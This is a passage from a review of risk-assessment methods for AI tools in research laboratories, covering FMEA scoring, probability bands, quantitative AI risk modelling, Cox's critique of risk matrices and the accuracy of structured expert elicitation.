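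The study had no control group, so it is harder to say what caused the improvement. The team rescored only the worst risks, and some of these would probably have improved anyway after an unusually bad year. The closest to a control is the Roche line, which did not get the pneumatic tubes. Its share of late samples fell by 5.8 percentage points, compared with more than nine on the other two lines, so the tubes may account for less than half of the improvement on those two lines. This comparison is also weak, because the Roche line handles fewer and less urgent samples. Wei and colleagues conclude that intelligent control is more efficient than manual management, but a before-and-after study of this kind cannot show that.

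### What the scores lose

Hardware failures, at 52 a year, and late samples on the Beckman line, at 95,409 a year, both have an occurrence score of 5, although the late samples are about 1,800 times as frequent. Scores 1 to 4 together cover only a 260-fold range in frequency.

The occurrence score does not reflect the study's clearest success. Late samples on the Beckman line fell by 80%, from 95,409 to 18,611, but the occurrence score stayed at 5. The RPN fell from 60 to 20 only because the detection score dropped from 3 to 1. Across the whole table, detection scores fell for all 15 risks, while occurrence scores fell for only seven. If the detection scores had stayed the same, eight of the 15 risks would still be high.

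Unlike many of the occurrence scores, the detection scores are not based on counts. The team gives a score of 1, the best possible, to any failure that sets off an automatic alert in real time, so adding a dashboard can produce the best score even if nobody responds to it. An alert can help if a member of staff then fetches the missing tube, but it does not shorten the delay by itself.

The unit also matters. The team scored events per year, not per sample. Tubes of the wrong type made up 0.0016% of samples on each line, which is about 2, 8 and 13 a year, so the same error rate scored 2, 3 and 4. A manager who wants to know where most errors happen needs the yearly count, but one who wants to know which line works best needs the rate. (All the errors before analysis have identical rates on the three lines in the first round. The team probably took one rate for the whole hospital and multiplied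 it by each line's volume.)

Readers can't tell from a score of 5 whether it came from a judgement or a count. Hardware failures are listed at exactly 52 a year on all three lines, which looks more like an estimate of "about once a week" than a count. At 51 a year, the score would be 4, and the Roche line's RPN would fall from 60 to 48, changing its rating from high to medium. A laboratory that copies this method should record the yearly figure and its source next to each frequency score.

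### Measuring detection

Detection can also be measured. Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024), in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, show how to do it in a radiotherapy clinic where physicists check every treatment plan twice. Suppose that N plans contain a certain error and that each check catches a share c of the errors that reach it. The numbers caught by the two checks are then

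N₁ = N × c and N₂ = (N − N₁) × c,

which gives

c = 1 − N₂/N₁ and N = N₁² / (N₁ − N₂).

In 2,358 plans, the first check caught eight dose calculation errors and the second caught two more. Each check therefore caught about 75% of the errors that reached it, and there were about 11 errors in total, one of which got past both checks. The error occurred in about 0.5% of plans and went undetected about 6% of the time. An expert group's published consensus was 0.15% and 2%. At the experts' rate of occurrence, the clinic would have expected three or four errors, and the probability of ten or more was about 0.3%. Kim and colleagues reject the experts' estimate of occurrence for their clinic but consider the data too few to reject the estimate for detection.

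A research laboratory could do the same with two readers of AI-drafted protocols, without planting any errors. The method assumes that both readers are equally good. If the second one reads less carefully, knowing that a colleague has already checked the draft, the formula overestimates the share of errors that the checks catch and underestimates the number of errors. The formula fails if the second reader catches as many errors as the first.

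The laboratory also has to decide beforehand how serious an error must be to count. When the clinic recorded every wrong outline of an organ, including trivial ones, occurrence and detection both scored 10, compared with the experts' scores of 5 and 6. With a low severity score of 2, the RPN was 200, close to the experts' 5 × 6 × 6.2 = 186, even though the two analyses covered very different errors.

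### Probability bands for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the probability of each sequence of events that could lead to an accident. Engineers developed it for fields such as nuclear power and spaceflight, where there are too few serious accidents to estimate their probability by counting them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns the method into a workbook for general-purpose AI systems.

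Assessors go through a list of the system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item they write scenarios that lead from the system to a harm, and split each scenario into steps. A simple case has three:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse).

Test results can support the estimate for a step. For example, if testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors treat this as partial evidence of how often a real user would succeed, and record how well the test matches the scenario.

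The assessors then choose bands instead of exact values. Each likelihood band spans a factor of ten, from "between 1 in 10 and certain" down to "between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million". Events that are practically impossible have a separate level. The six harm bands start at one death or $10 million in damage and end at 500 million deaths. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9, which roughly follows expected harm. For example, at least a 1-in-10 chance of 20 deaths (at least two expected deaths) and at least a 1-in-10,000 chance of 40,000 deaths (at least four) are both level 5.

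Even the lowest band of harm is far above the damage caused by most laboratory accidents. A spoiled batch worth €400 and a ruined detector worth €8,000 both fall below it, so a laboratory would have to add lower bands, such as €100 to €1,000 and €1,000 to €10,000.

Tenfold bands would have preserved some of the information lost in the Shenzhen scores. Hardware failures, at 52 a year, would be three bands below late samples on the Beckman line. But the fall in late samples from 95,409 to 18,611 would still not show, because both numbers lie between 10,000 and 100,000. Only the Roche line would change bands, because its late samples roughly halved, from 13,939 to 7,365. Bands are useful for sorting risks of very different sizes, but a laboratory needs the counts to tell whether a control works.

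When several assessors disagree, they compare their reasons, and the workbook records the highest estimate that remains after the discussion. Wisakanto and colleagues do this to avoid underestimating risks, but it also makes the result depend on the size of the team. Suppose each assessor independently has a one-in-three chance of choosing a level that is too high. The highest estimate is then too high 56% of the time with two assessors and 87% of the time with five. Discussion should remove some of these errors, but it would be safer to record all the estimates. Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that the levels depend on judgement and that another team may not reproduce them exactly.

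### From benchmark scores to a simulated risk

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, goes further and produces a full probability distribution. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, developed the method on cyberattacks. It has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. The possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack number 560 in the paper's example, so the analysts keep a few that are plausible and representative.
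2. Build a model of each scenario from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from past incidents and other statistics.
4. Pick a benchmark that tests skills relevant to each quantity and that current models have not yet mastered.
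5. Ask experts how the quantity would change with an AI model of a given ability.
6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

The fifth step connects test results to the risk. The analysts rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and choose about five of them. For each one, they ask the experts to suppose that this is the hardest task a model can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten. How likely would a criminal group with access to the model then be to succeed at, say, writing a certain kind of malware? The experts answer under the IDEA procedure, and the analysts interpolate between the five levels. When a new model comes out, they can look up its benchmark score and read off an estimate without calling the experts back. (The project also tried language models as substitutes for the experts.)

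A laboratory could make a similar map for a drafting tool. In an invented example, a panel expects 60 wrong quantities per 1,000 drafts if the tool can reliably do only single dilutions, 20 if it can also do serial dilutions, and 5 if it can also convert between suppliers' units. After an update, the laboratory runs the benchmark and has a new estimate the same day. It can then check the estimate against some drafts.

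The simulation handles disagreement between experts well because it takes all the values in each round from one expert. Suppose an attack has three stages, and an optimist gives each a 10% chance of success while a pessimist gives each 50%. Their overall probabilities are 0.1% and 12.5%, which average 6.3%. If the simulation picked an expert at random for each stage, the average would be only 0.3³ = 2.7%, because most rounds would combine the optimist's estimates for some stages with the pessimist's for others.

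The result is a statement such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year", which a decision-maker can compare with a limit and check against later events. Murray and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. They have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, and there are few real outcomes to compare the results with. Their simulation covers uncertainty about average values but not random variation from year to year, so it probably understates the chance of extreme losses. It also leaves out some connections, such as the possibility that more attackers may try when success becomes more likely.

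As one check, the analysts gave an expert reviewer 12 probabilities, including three for which they had falsified both the number and the reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer, and spotting a planted error is easier than knowing the right value. A single risk model can also take experts up to a month of part-time work, which few laboratories could justify for a drafting tool.

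### Judgement, data and results compared

The three schemes mix judgement and data in different places.

| Scheme | Judgement | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Severity, detection, and occurrence where there were no records | Events in laboratory records and equipment logs | An RPN from 1 to 125 and one of three risk levels |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | The scenarios and the choice of bands | Test results and other evidence for individual steps | A risk level from 0 to 9, with written reasons |
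| Murray and colleagues | The scenarios and the map from benchmark scores to risk | Past incidents and benchmark scores | A probability distribution of yearly damage |

The Shenzhen team had the best data because it counted failures directly, but it lost detail by sorting them into five categories. SaferAI's method gives the most informative result, but it relies on experts to estimate damage from benchmark scores, which is a long extrapolation. A laboratory that logs its AI tools' errors could combine the strengths of both by using counts like the Shenzhen team's in a simulation like SaferAI's.

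No published study appears to apply a risk matrix, an expert panel and measured failure rates together to an AI tool in a research laboratory. Nair and colleagues came close when they used a panel and an FMEA to assess automatic radiotherapy planning, but they did so in a clinical setting. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) analyses an AI agent that searches the web and summarises what it finds for a researcher. It scores the agent's risks from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood and gives a written reason for each score, but the scores are judgements, not measured rates. For instance, it rates the impact of false information in the agent's memory at 3, on the assumption that users will check the outputs. A laboratory could measure how often users check by planting a few errors.

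## Whether risk matrices rank risks correctly

Cox (2008) argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that risk matrices, which a laboratory might use to sort its uses of AI, often fail to put larger risks in higher categories. He estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. He also argued that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, that managers can't use its categories to decide how to divide a budget among controls, and that two users may give the same risk opposite ratings. Clearer instructions can reduce disagreement between users, but the other problems would remain even if everyone agreed on every category.

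"Risk" in this argument means frequency multiplied by severity, or the expected loss.

### A matrix that puts every pair in the wrong order

Cox's central example, which Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, restate, is a matrix with two rows and two columns. Frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, with a cut at 0.5. A hazard is high if both values are at least 0.5, low if both are below 0.5, and medium otherwise. Suppose that the more severe hazards are rarer, so that

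frequency = 0.75 − severity.

If s is the severity, the risk is

s × (0.75 − s) = 0.1406 − (s − 0.375)².

Risk on this line peaks at 0.140625, when the severity is 0.375, and falls by the square of the distance from that severity. Hazards with a severity between 0.25 and 0.5 are rated low. They are less than 0.125 from the peak, so their risk is more than 0.140625 − 0.125² = 0.125. All other hazards on the line are at least 0.125 from the peak, so their risk is 0.125 or less. They are all rated medium, because two numbers that add up to 0.75 can't both be 0.5 or more. Every medium hazard on this line therefore carries less risk than every low one.

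A laboratory would rank the hazards more accurately by tossing a coin than by using the matrix. If the severities range evenly from 0 to 0.75, a third of the hazards are rated low and two-thirds medium. Four in nine random pairs then have different ratings, and the matrix ranks all of these pairs in the wrong order. If the laboratory tosses a coin for the pairs with the same rating, it ranks only 28% of all pairs correctly, compared with 50% if it tosses a coin for every pair.

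A risk matrix does not necessarily fail when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that severe events tend to be rare. The result also depends on where the hazards lie in the grid. If frequency = 1.2 − severity, for example, hazards in the middle of the line are rated high and the rest medium, and every pair with different ratings is in the right order.

The word "unambiguously" also matters in Cox's estimate of 10%, because a matrix can often rank two hazards correctly without guaranteeing their order. Suppose that hazards are spread evenly over a two-by-two grid. A difference in rating guarantees the right order only if one hazard is rated high and the other low, which happens in 2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 12.5% of pairs. But among all pairs with different ratings, the hazard with the higher rating carries more risk about 92% of the time.

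### Why errors by AI tools may fit the pattern

Cox, as quoted by the publisher Wolters Kluwer, writes that matrices can be very useful when frequency and severity rise together. But he suspects that the two are often negatively correlated, for example when rare events are grave and frequent ones are minor. Errors by AI tools could easily follow this pattern. In the invented example below, the matrix divides frequency at 12 events a year and severity at €1,000 per event.

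| Error by the AI tool | Events a year | Loss per event | Rating | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly formatted table that someone has to fix | 20 | €5 | Medium | €100 |
| Wrong quantity that spoils a batch | 11 | €400 | Low | €4,400 |
| Robot command that ruins a detector | 0.05 | €8,000 | Medium | €400 |

The spoiled batches cost the laboratory 11 times as much as the detector and 44 times as much as the tables, but they are the only risk rated low.

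Vatanpour and colleagues explain that this pattern may be common because organisations work hardest to prevent the gravest events, which makes those events rare. A laboratory does the same if it puts a guard on its detector but lets formatting errors pass.

Likelihood and severity could also be positively correlated. A model probably makes more mistakes with unusual reagents, and some of those are also the most dangerous. A laboratory can check in its own log whether its more severe errors are also rarer.

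### Why better colouring is not enough

Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains why no choice of colours can remove the problem. Hazards of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, since a higher severity needs a lower frequency to give the same product. Cell borders are only horizontal or vertical, so they can't follow the curve.

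Suppose a red cell, which marks the highest risks, shares a border with a green cell, which marks the lowest. The equal-risk curve through the middle of that border cuts both cells. Part of the green cell lies above the curve and part of the red cell lies below it, so some hazards rated green carry more risk than some rated red.

Cox therefore sets three modest conditions. Every red risk must be larger than every green one, a small increase must not move a risk straight from green to red, and equal risks should have the same colour as far as the grid allows. With three colours and bands of equal width that start at zero, a three-by-three matrix has only one colouring that meets these conditions. The left column and the bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the rest are yellow. A four-by-four matrix also has only one such colouring, with four red cells in the top right corner.

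Under this colouring, a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome is green, because the lowest of three equal probability bands runs from 0 to 33%. No laboratory would accept that risk, which suggests that equal bands are a poor choice for serious accidents.

Few designers seem to follow these conditions. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed 30 oil and gas papers that use matrices. According to a summary by the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), most of the papers coloured the cells inconsistently, and some red cells carried less risk than some yellow ones. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* (Jensen, Bird and Nichols, 2022) cites a survey of 99 hospitals in England that all used a five-by-five grid and multiplied the two scores. The hospitals divided the products into coloured bands in 28 different ways, so the same two scores could lead to different ratings between hospitals.

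### Range compression and rank reversal

Range compression means that risks of very different sizes fall into the same category. In SPE's example, a matrix's top category starts at losses of $20 million. A loss of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost from its 2010 blowout, would get the same score as a $20 million loss, although it is 2,500 times as large. The occurrence scale in the Shenzhen study had the same weakness.

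Compression can lead to rank reversal, in which the smaller risk gets the higher rating. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, takes an example from Cox that uses a US military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category. An ounce counts as negligible, so the first leak gets a medium rating, while the second counts as marginal or critical and gets a high one. But the first leak loses

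1 ounce × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds a week,

more than five times as much as the second. The mistake comes from scoring the severity of a single spill and then compressing the frequencies into one category. An AI tool that wastes a little reagent in every well of every plate could hide its cost in the same way.

Krisper's second example compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On his scales the car scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the plane 4 × 1 = 4, so the car ranks higher. The plane loses 200 litres a year and the car only 26. (Krisper gives about 100 litres for the car, which understates his own case.)

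### Arithmetic on the scores

Krisper lists 24 problems, from vague categories to late feedback, and admits that several of them also affect quantitative methods. For example, any analysis can leave out an important factor. The problems with arithmetic are specific to scores. An ordinal scale gives an analyst no basis for choosing whether to add the scores, multiply them or weight them. If a scale includes 0, multiplying by 0 gives 0 whatever the other score is.

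The direction of the numbering can also change the ranking. In the review that SPE summarises, five of the 30 papers gave the lowest numbers to the worst outcomes, while the rest gave them the highest. In the earlier example, hazard B (likelihood 2, severity 3) ranked above hazard A (likelihood 1, severity 5). If both scales are reversed, A scores 5 × 1 = 5 and B scores 4 × 3 = 12. A lower product now means a greater risk, so A ranks first.

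Weighted averages have a different weakness, because good scores can conceal a failed control. In the CDC's tool for biological risks, if a control with a weight of 15% goes from the best score (1) to the worst (4), the likelihood score rises by only

0.15 × (4 − 1) = 0.45

on a scale that is three points long. In a chain of probabilities, the same failure can matter far more. If a colleague usually misses 15% of the errors in AI-written drafts and then stops reading them, 6.7 times as many errors get through.

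### Evidence from blood transfusions

Vatanpour and colleagues looked for Cox's problem in real data. They took 12 infections that donated blood can transmit, used Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996 for their frequencies, and judged the severity of each on a scale from 10 to 100,000. The rank correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, the kind of negative correlation that worried Cox.

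The range compression was severe, because the low band contained risks from 0.003 to 3, a factor of 1,000. The matrix rated ten of the infections low and two medium, which left 46 of the 66 possible pairs tied. It ranked the other 20 pairs correctly, since both medium risks, Epstein–Barr virus (90) and cytomegalovirus (40), were larger than the largest low risk, TT virus (3).

The researchers had to generate data to find a reversal. They fitted a curve to the 12 infections and added four points in a gap where they had no observations. Two of these points fell in the medium band with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, well below the 3 for TT virus. Reversals could therefore occur close to real data, although none occurred among the real infections. That result might change with different judgements of severity, or with a set that included more of the high risks that years of blood screening had removed.

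Vatanpour and colleagues want organisations to keep using risk matrices. They recommend checking for a negative correlation first, then using the ratings to inform decisions but not to determine them.

### Whether people read a matrix correctly

A matrix that ranks risks correctly is of little use if people misread it. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested how well people read matrices in two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. Participants saw one or two imaginary flood risks on a five-by-five matrix or in a short text, then answered 18 questions that required them to compare risks. Each likelihood category represented a likelihood about five times that of the previous one, as in the UK's National Risk Register.

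In the first experiment, with 1,426 people, the average score was 7.60 with a standard matrix, 7.20 with square cells, 7.75 with cells that grow towards the high-risk corner, and 7.21 with text. Only the growing cells were significantly better than the text, and the difference was small.

The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the labels and the position of the key. Some participants saw the categories labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw geometric labels (1, 5, 25, 125 and 625), which show that each step is a fivefold increase. All participants were told about the fivefold steps. The table gives the average scores out of 18.

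| Labels | Explanation of categories | Standard matrix | Growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5 | On the axes or in the text | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625 | On the axes or in the text | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

Geometric labels raised the average score from 7.61 to 10.39. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers excluded questions about how many times larger one risk was than another, which are easier to answer with geometric labels. The labels seem to have helped more than the grid did, because people who read a text with geometric labels and a separate key scored 10.91, almost as high as the best matrix group.

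Most participants in the experiments had no experience with risk matrices, and they compared risks that someone else had already placed on the grid. The results are therefore much more useful for deciding how a laboratory should present its ratings to staff than for judging whether those ratings are right. Even with the best design, participants got about seven of the 18 questions wrong.

Colour can mislead people too. The Winton Centre's leaflet *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, from the Cambridge group behind these experiments, reports that people prefer to move a risk into a cell of another colour, and that highly numerate people are the most likely to have this preference. A laboratory might then pay for a small improvement that moves a risk from red to yellow instead of a larger one that leaves it in red. The leaflet advises against using colour when the aim is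 to inform rather than persuade. *Color and Risk Evaluation* says colour may still be reasonable where it marks the level at which staff have to act.

### The defenders' reply

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts Cox's points but thinks they miss the purpose of a matrix, which is to give a rough order of priority and a focus for discussion before a manager chooses the controls. A risk among the ten highest needs attention, and it hardly matters whether it is third or fourth. In one of Talbot's examples, a group at first thinks a slip on water from a leaking kitchen pipe is unlikely, then finds more than seven cases in ten years of incident reports. The rating rises only from very low to low, but a plumber costs little, so the group should fix the pipe anyway.

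This is a good answer to the complaint that matrices can't allocate a budget, and a fair one to errors in ranking risks that are close together. It does not deal with the spoiled batches in the invented example, which cost 11 times as much as the detector and would not appear on a list of the higher-rated risks. Talbot also argues that any assessment tool can give identical ratings to different risks. That is true of tools that sort risks into categories, but estimates in euros distinguish a risk of €4,400 a year from one of €400.

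Talbot's more useful advice is to name the consequence, the asset at risk, the source and the event when describing a risk. "Loss of confidential data" could mean a stolen laptop or an unpublished sequence that a student pastes into a chatbot, and these differ in likelihood and need different controls. Talbot expects independent teams to reach similar ratings once the risks and categories are clear. However, Jensen and colleagues summarise a study in which Ball and Watt asked students to rate the risk of deadly falls in photographs of three public places, and the ratings were neither accurate nor consistent. The students had learned how to use a matrix, but had no specific training in judging likelihood or severity.

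Some critics would not use a matrix even under time pressure. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* recommends either a very simple calculation with uncategorised numbers or an informal review by experts. This advice is persuasive for risks that a laboratory can roughly count and price. Someone who can choose between "1 to 10 a year" and "10 to 100 a year" can usually offer a best guess, and multiplying a guess at frequency by a guess at cost takes seconds. The advice is less persuasive for injuries, because many people would rather choose a category than put a price on a lost finger.

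Neither side has much evidence about how matrices affect decisions. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. A matrix is easiest to defend as a first screen, which is one of the uses given in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*. The main concern with that use is that a large risk could end up in the lowest category.

### Repairs and what they leave unsolved

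Numeric bands are probably the most valuable repair. Suppose that each band covers a factor of ten and the laboratory adds the two ranks. For frequency, 0.01 to 0.1 events a year gets a 1, and 10 to 100 a year gets a 4. For losses, €1 to €10 gets a 1, and €1,000 to €10,000 gets a 4. The three errors by the AI tool then score as follows:

badly formatted tables: 4 + 1 = 5

spoiled batches: 4 + 3 = 7

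ruined detector: 1 + 4 = 5

The batches now rank first. With such bands, two risks are also sure to be ranked correctly if their totals differ by at least two points. All risks with the same total lie within a hundredfold range, and each extra point moves that range up by a factor of ten. The ranges for 5 and 7 therefore don't overlap, while those for 5 and 6 do. This holds whatever the correlation between frequency and severity, so the change answers much of Cox's objection. It also makes the categories less ambiguous, and the lowest frequency band no longer has to include a 30% chance of disaster.

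This works only if the laboratory adds the ranks. Talbot adds them but wrongly says that multiplying would give the same priorities. Ranks of 1 and 5 have a larger sum than ranks of 2 and 3, but a smaller product.

Numeric bands still compress the range, so the tables and the detector tie at 5 although one costs four times as much as the other. *Risk assessment frames of reference*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, describes tenfold bands as too coarse because they treat losses of $12,000 and $95,000 as equal. Narrower bands would help if people can estimate precisely enough to use them. A small change near the edge of a band can also change the score. If the tool spoiled nine batches a year instead of 11, the total would drop from 7 to 6 and the guarantee would be lost. The highest band also needs an upper limit, because without one a catastrophe could get the same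 score as a much smaller loss.

Geometric labels, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, show the size of each step. If they match the bands, they also answer part of the objection to arithmetic, because they represent real ratios and multiplying them puts risks in the same order as adding the ranks. The bands are still just as wide, and Sutherland and colleagues warn that such numbers could make a rough judgement look more precise than it is.

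Better wording can reduce disagreement over the categories. Jensen and Hansen (2020), in *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns*, asked students to place 48 words and phrases on scales from 0 to 100, and used the answers of 84 of them to find sets of labels with nearly equal spacing. Ratings of "almost incredible" had a standard deviation of 31 points, so it would make a poor label. Jensen and colleagues later surveyed people with experience in occupational safety and confirmed most of the recommended labels, but changed some of the words for probability. Even if everyone understands the labels in the same way, the grid can rank two risks in the wrong order.

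Another repair is to show a risk as an area across several cells. If a tool makes four errors in 200 drafts, for instance, its error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%. That range covers parts of two tenfold bands, which a single cell would hide. In *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz (2025) asked healthcare professionals to assess the same scenarios with a standard matrix and with areas. The results differed systematically, especially for probabilities. The scenarios had no known answers, so the comparison doesn't show which ratings were closer to the truth. If several people draw areas, the laboratory also needs a rule for combining them. *A comparative overview of aggregation methods of a graphical risk assessment* examines this problem for critical infrastructure.

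Override rules deal with rare disasters by requiring stricter treatment whatever the score. *Risk analyses in the intersection between patient and workplace safety*, a study of hospital support services, notes that a low probability tends to move severe events out of the red area, so managers pay less attention to them. The University of Illinois and the California draft both have override rules for some uses or outcomes. A similar rule could fix the weakness of averages by requiring a review whenever any essential control gets the worst score.

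An override does not make the ranking more accurate in Cox's sense. It can put a rare death above a frequent nuisance with a larger expected loss, and many laboratories would want that. It also can't raise the rank of the spoiled batches, because their severity is moderate and their controls may all be in place. A laboratory would identify that risk only by using finer bands or by multiplying 11 by €400.

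## Whether expert probabilities are accurate

A laboratory has no records of events that have never happened there, such as a robot arm hitting a detector, so it may have to rely on a panel's estimate. Advocates of structured panels consider such estimates good enough to use if the procedure limits known biases. Critics reply that no procedure can create knowledge the panel lacks, and that a figure like "0.5% of faulty runs" makes a guess look like a measurement.

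A single probability is almost impossible to check. If the panel gives a probability of 0.5% and the arm hits the detector next week, the panel may have been wrong or the laboratory unlucky. Many estimates together are easier to check, because accurate experts' 80% ranges should contain the true value about 80% of the time. Researchers have run such tests in ecology, engineering and other fields, though not on AI tools in research laboratories.

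### Forecasts for the Great Barrier Reef

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the IDEA procedure, in which participants make private estimates in two rounds. They asked 76 people 14 questions about coming events on the reef, such as the catch of coral trout and the number of days with water above 28°C. They split the participants randomly into eight groups, and 58 stayed for the second round. They could score only 13 questions because the method of recording stranded turtles changed during the study.

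In the first round, the typical group's 80% ranges contained the true answer to nine of the 13 questions (69%). In the second round, they contained ten (77%), which is as close to 80% as 13 questions allow. The typical width of the ranges stayed at about a fifth of the span of everyone's answers, so the improvement did not come from widening them.

This is encouraging, but the improvement amounts to one question. For a single group, ten hits out of 13 are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from 46% to 95%. Having eight groups helps less than it might seem, because they all answered the same questions and one surprising event could make them all wrong. The study also had no control group, so some participants may have improved simply because they looked at the questions again.

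When participants changed a best estimate, they typically moved closer to the truth in 67% of cases. The group averages moved closer in 52%, barely better than chance. Some of the largest corrections came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant had entered a starfish density of 60 and explained during the discussion that it should have been 0.6. A laboratory could probably get part of this benefit by asking panellists to check their units.

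The evidence for using a group rather than an individual is stronger. In the second round, six of the eight groups gave more accurate best estimates than 75% of the individuals. Pooling the estimates of all 58 people brought no further improvement over groups of five to nine, which is encouraging for small laboratories.

Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. No peer had recommended the most accurate and best-calibrated participants. Women's 80% ranges contained the truth 81% of the time, compared with 61% for men's, partly because the women gave wider ranges. Yet participants recommended 85 men and 37 women as experts.

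### Cooke's model in 45 studies

Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, compared weighting experts by their performance on seed questions, as Cooke's model does, with weighting them equally and with using only the single best expert. They used 45 panels on subjects from nuclear accidents to volcanoes, and scored each result by multiplying its calibration by its information, which is higher when the ranges are narrower.

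Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of the 45 panels, although in one of these the difference was tiny. They scored higher than both equal weights and the best expert in 27 panels. In another 15, the procedure gave all the weight to the best expert, so performance weights and the best expert were identical.

Much of the advantage of performance weights came from narrower ranges. On calibration alone, they did better than equal weights in 30 panels, worse in ten, and the same in five. Weighting also can't help when every panel member lacks the relevant knowledge. In a study of how radioactive material moves through soil, all four experts did badly, and the calibration score was 0.0001 under every option. Cooke and Goossens attribute this to the small panel and bad luck.

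A serious objection to the comparison is that the analysts used the seed questions to set the weights, then judged the weights on the same questions and by the same score. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes several attempts to measure how much this matters. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on that question. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 panels, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40.

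Cooke objects that removing one question biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts have the same weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the forecast for tails becomes

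0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

The analyst then tests this forecast on the tail that was removed. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the combined forecast looks worse in both cases. The size of this bias depends on how far apart the experts are. If they say 60% and 40%, the forecast for the missing tail is 48%, so the bias is small.

Colson and Cooke therefore removed more questions at once. In 33 newer studies, they set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the other 20%, using every possible split. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 26 studies, which would happen less than once in 1,000 times if the two methods were equally good. Their average information score was about twice as high, but their average calibration score was only about 75% of that for equal weights. The higher combined scores came from narrower ranges that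 were somewhat less reliable. With ten seed questions, each split left only two for testing, so it was a weak test of calibration.

Colson and Cooke also cite a test by Eggstaff and colleagues that does not use the model's own score. It compared how close each method's central estimate was to the truth, and the performance-weighted estimate was closer in 74% of 75 million predictions. All of these predictions came from splitting the same 62 studies in different ways, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be. Still, the result makes it hard to dismiss the advantage as a product of the scoring rule.

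Hanea, McBride and colleagues write in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that the merits of performance weights are still disputed. For a safety decision, a range that misses the true value is usually worse than one that is too wide. Equal weights therefore seem the better default for a laboratory, unless it has plenty of good seed questions.

How the analyst pools the estimates may matter more than how they are weighted. In 18 of the same 33 studies, averaging the experts' percentiles gave a distribution that failed a calibration test at the 5% level. IDEA averages the ends of experts' ranges in much the same way. Equal-weight pools of the experts' full distributions failed in only one study. The reef groups did well with averaged ranges, but a laboratory that can pool full distributions should do so.

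A high score on seed questions also doesn't guarantee good answers to the real questions. In *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) gave eight steel experts nine seed questions. The top scorer received 30% of the weight in the combined estimates but apparently got a basic question wrong, saying that less than half of US pig iron goes into one common type of furnace. The other seven experts all said that most of it does, but the top scorer's weight left the combined estimate vague. Dong and colleagues suspect that the expert knew some parts of the industry much better than others. Similarly, a laboratory expert who is good at predicting pipetting faults may not be good at predicting false conclusions from data.

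### Correcting for related seed questions

Cooke's calibration score can also be unfair to experts when the seed questions are related. Calleo proposed a correction in October 2026 that divides the number of questions by a "design effect", which measures how much they overlap.

The two invented experts who answered ten seed questions earlier illustrate this correction. Expert A was overconfident, with a test statistic of 15.0, and expert B was well calibrated, with 1.5. Suppose the ten questions contain only as much information as five independent ones. The correction, in its simplest form, then halves the statistics to 7.5 and 0.75. A's calibration score rises from 0.002 to 0.06 and B's from 0.68 to 0.86. With the same information scores as before, A's share of the weight rises from 0.4% to 9%. A still has little influence, but the analyst no longer disregards A almost entirely because of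 what may have been one surprise.

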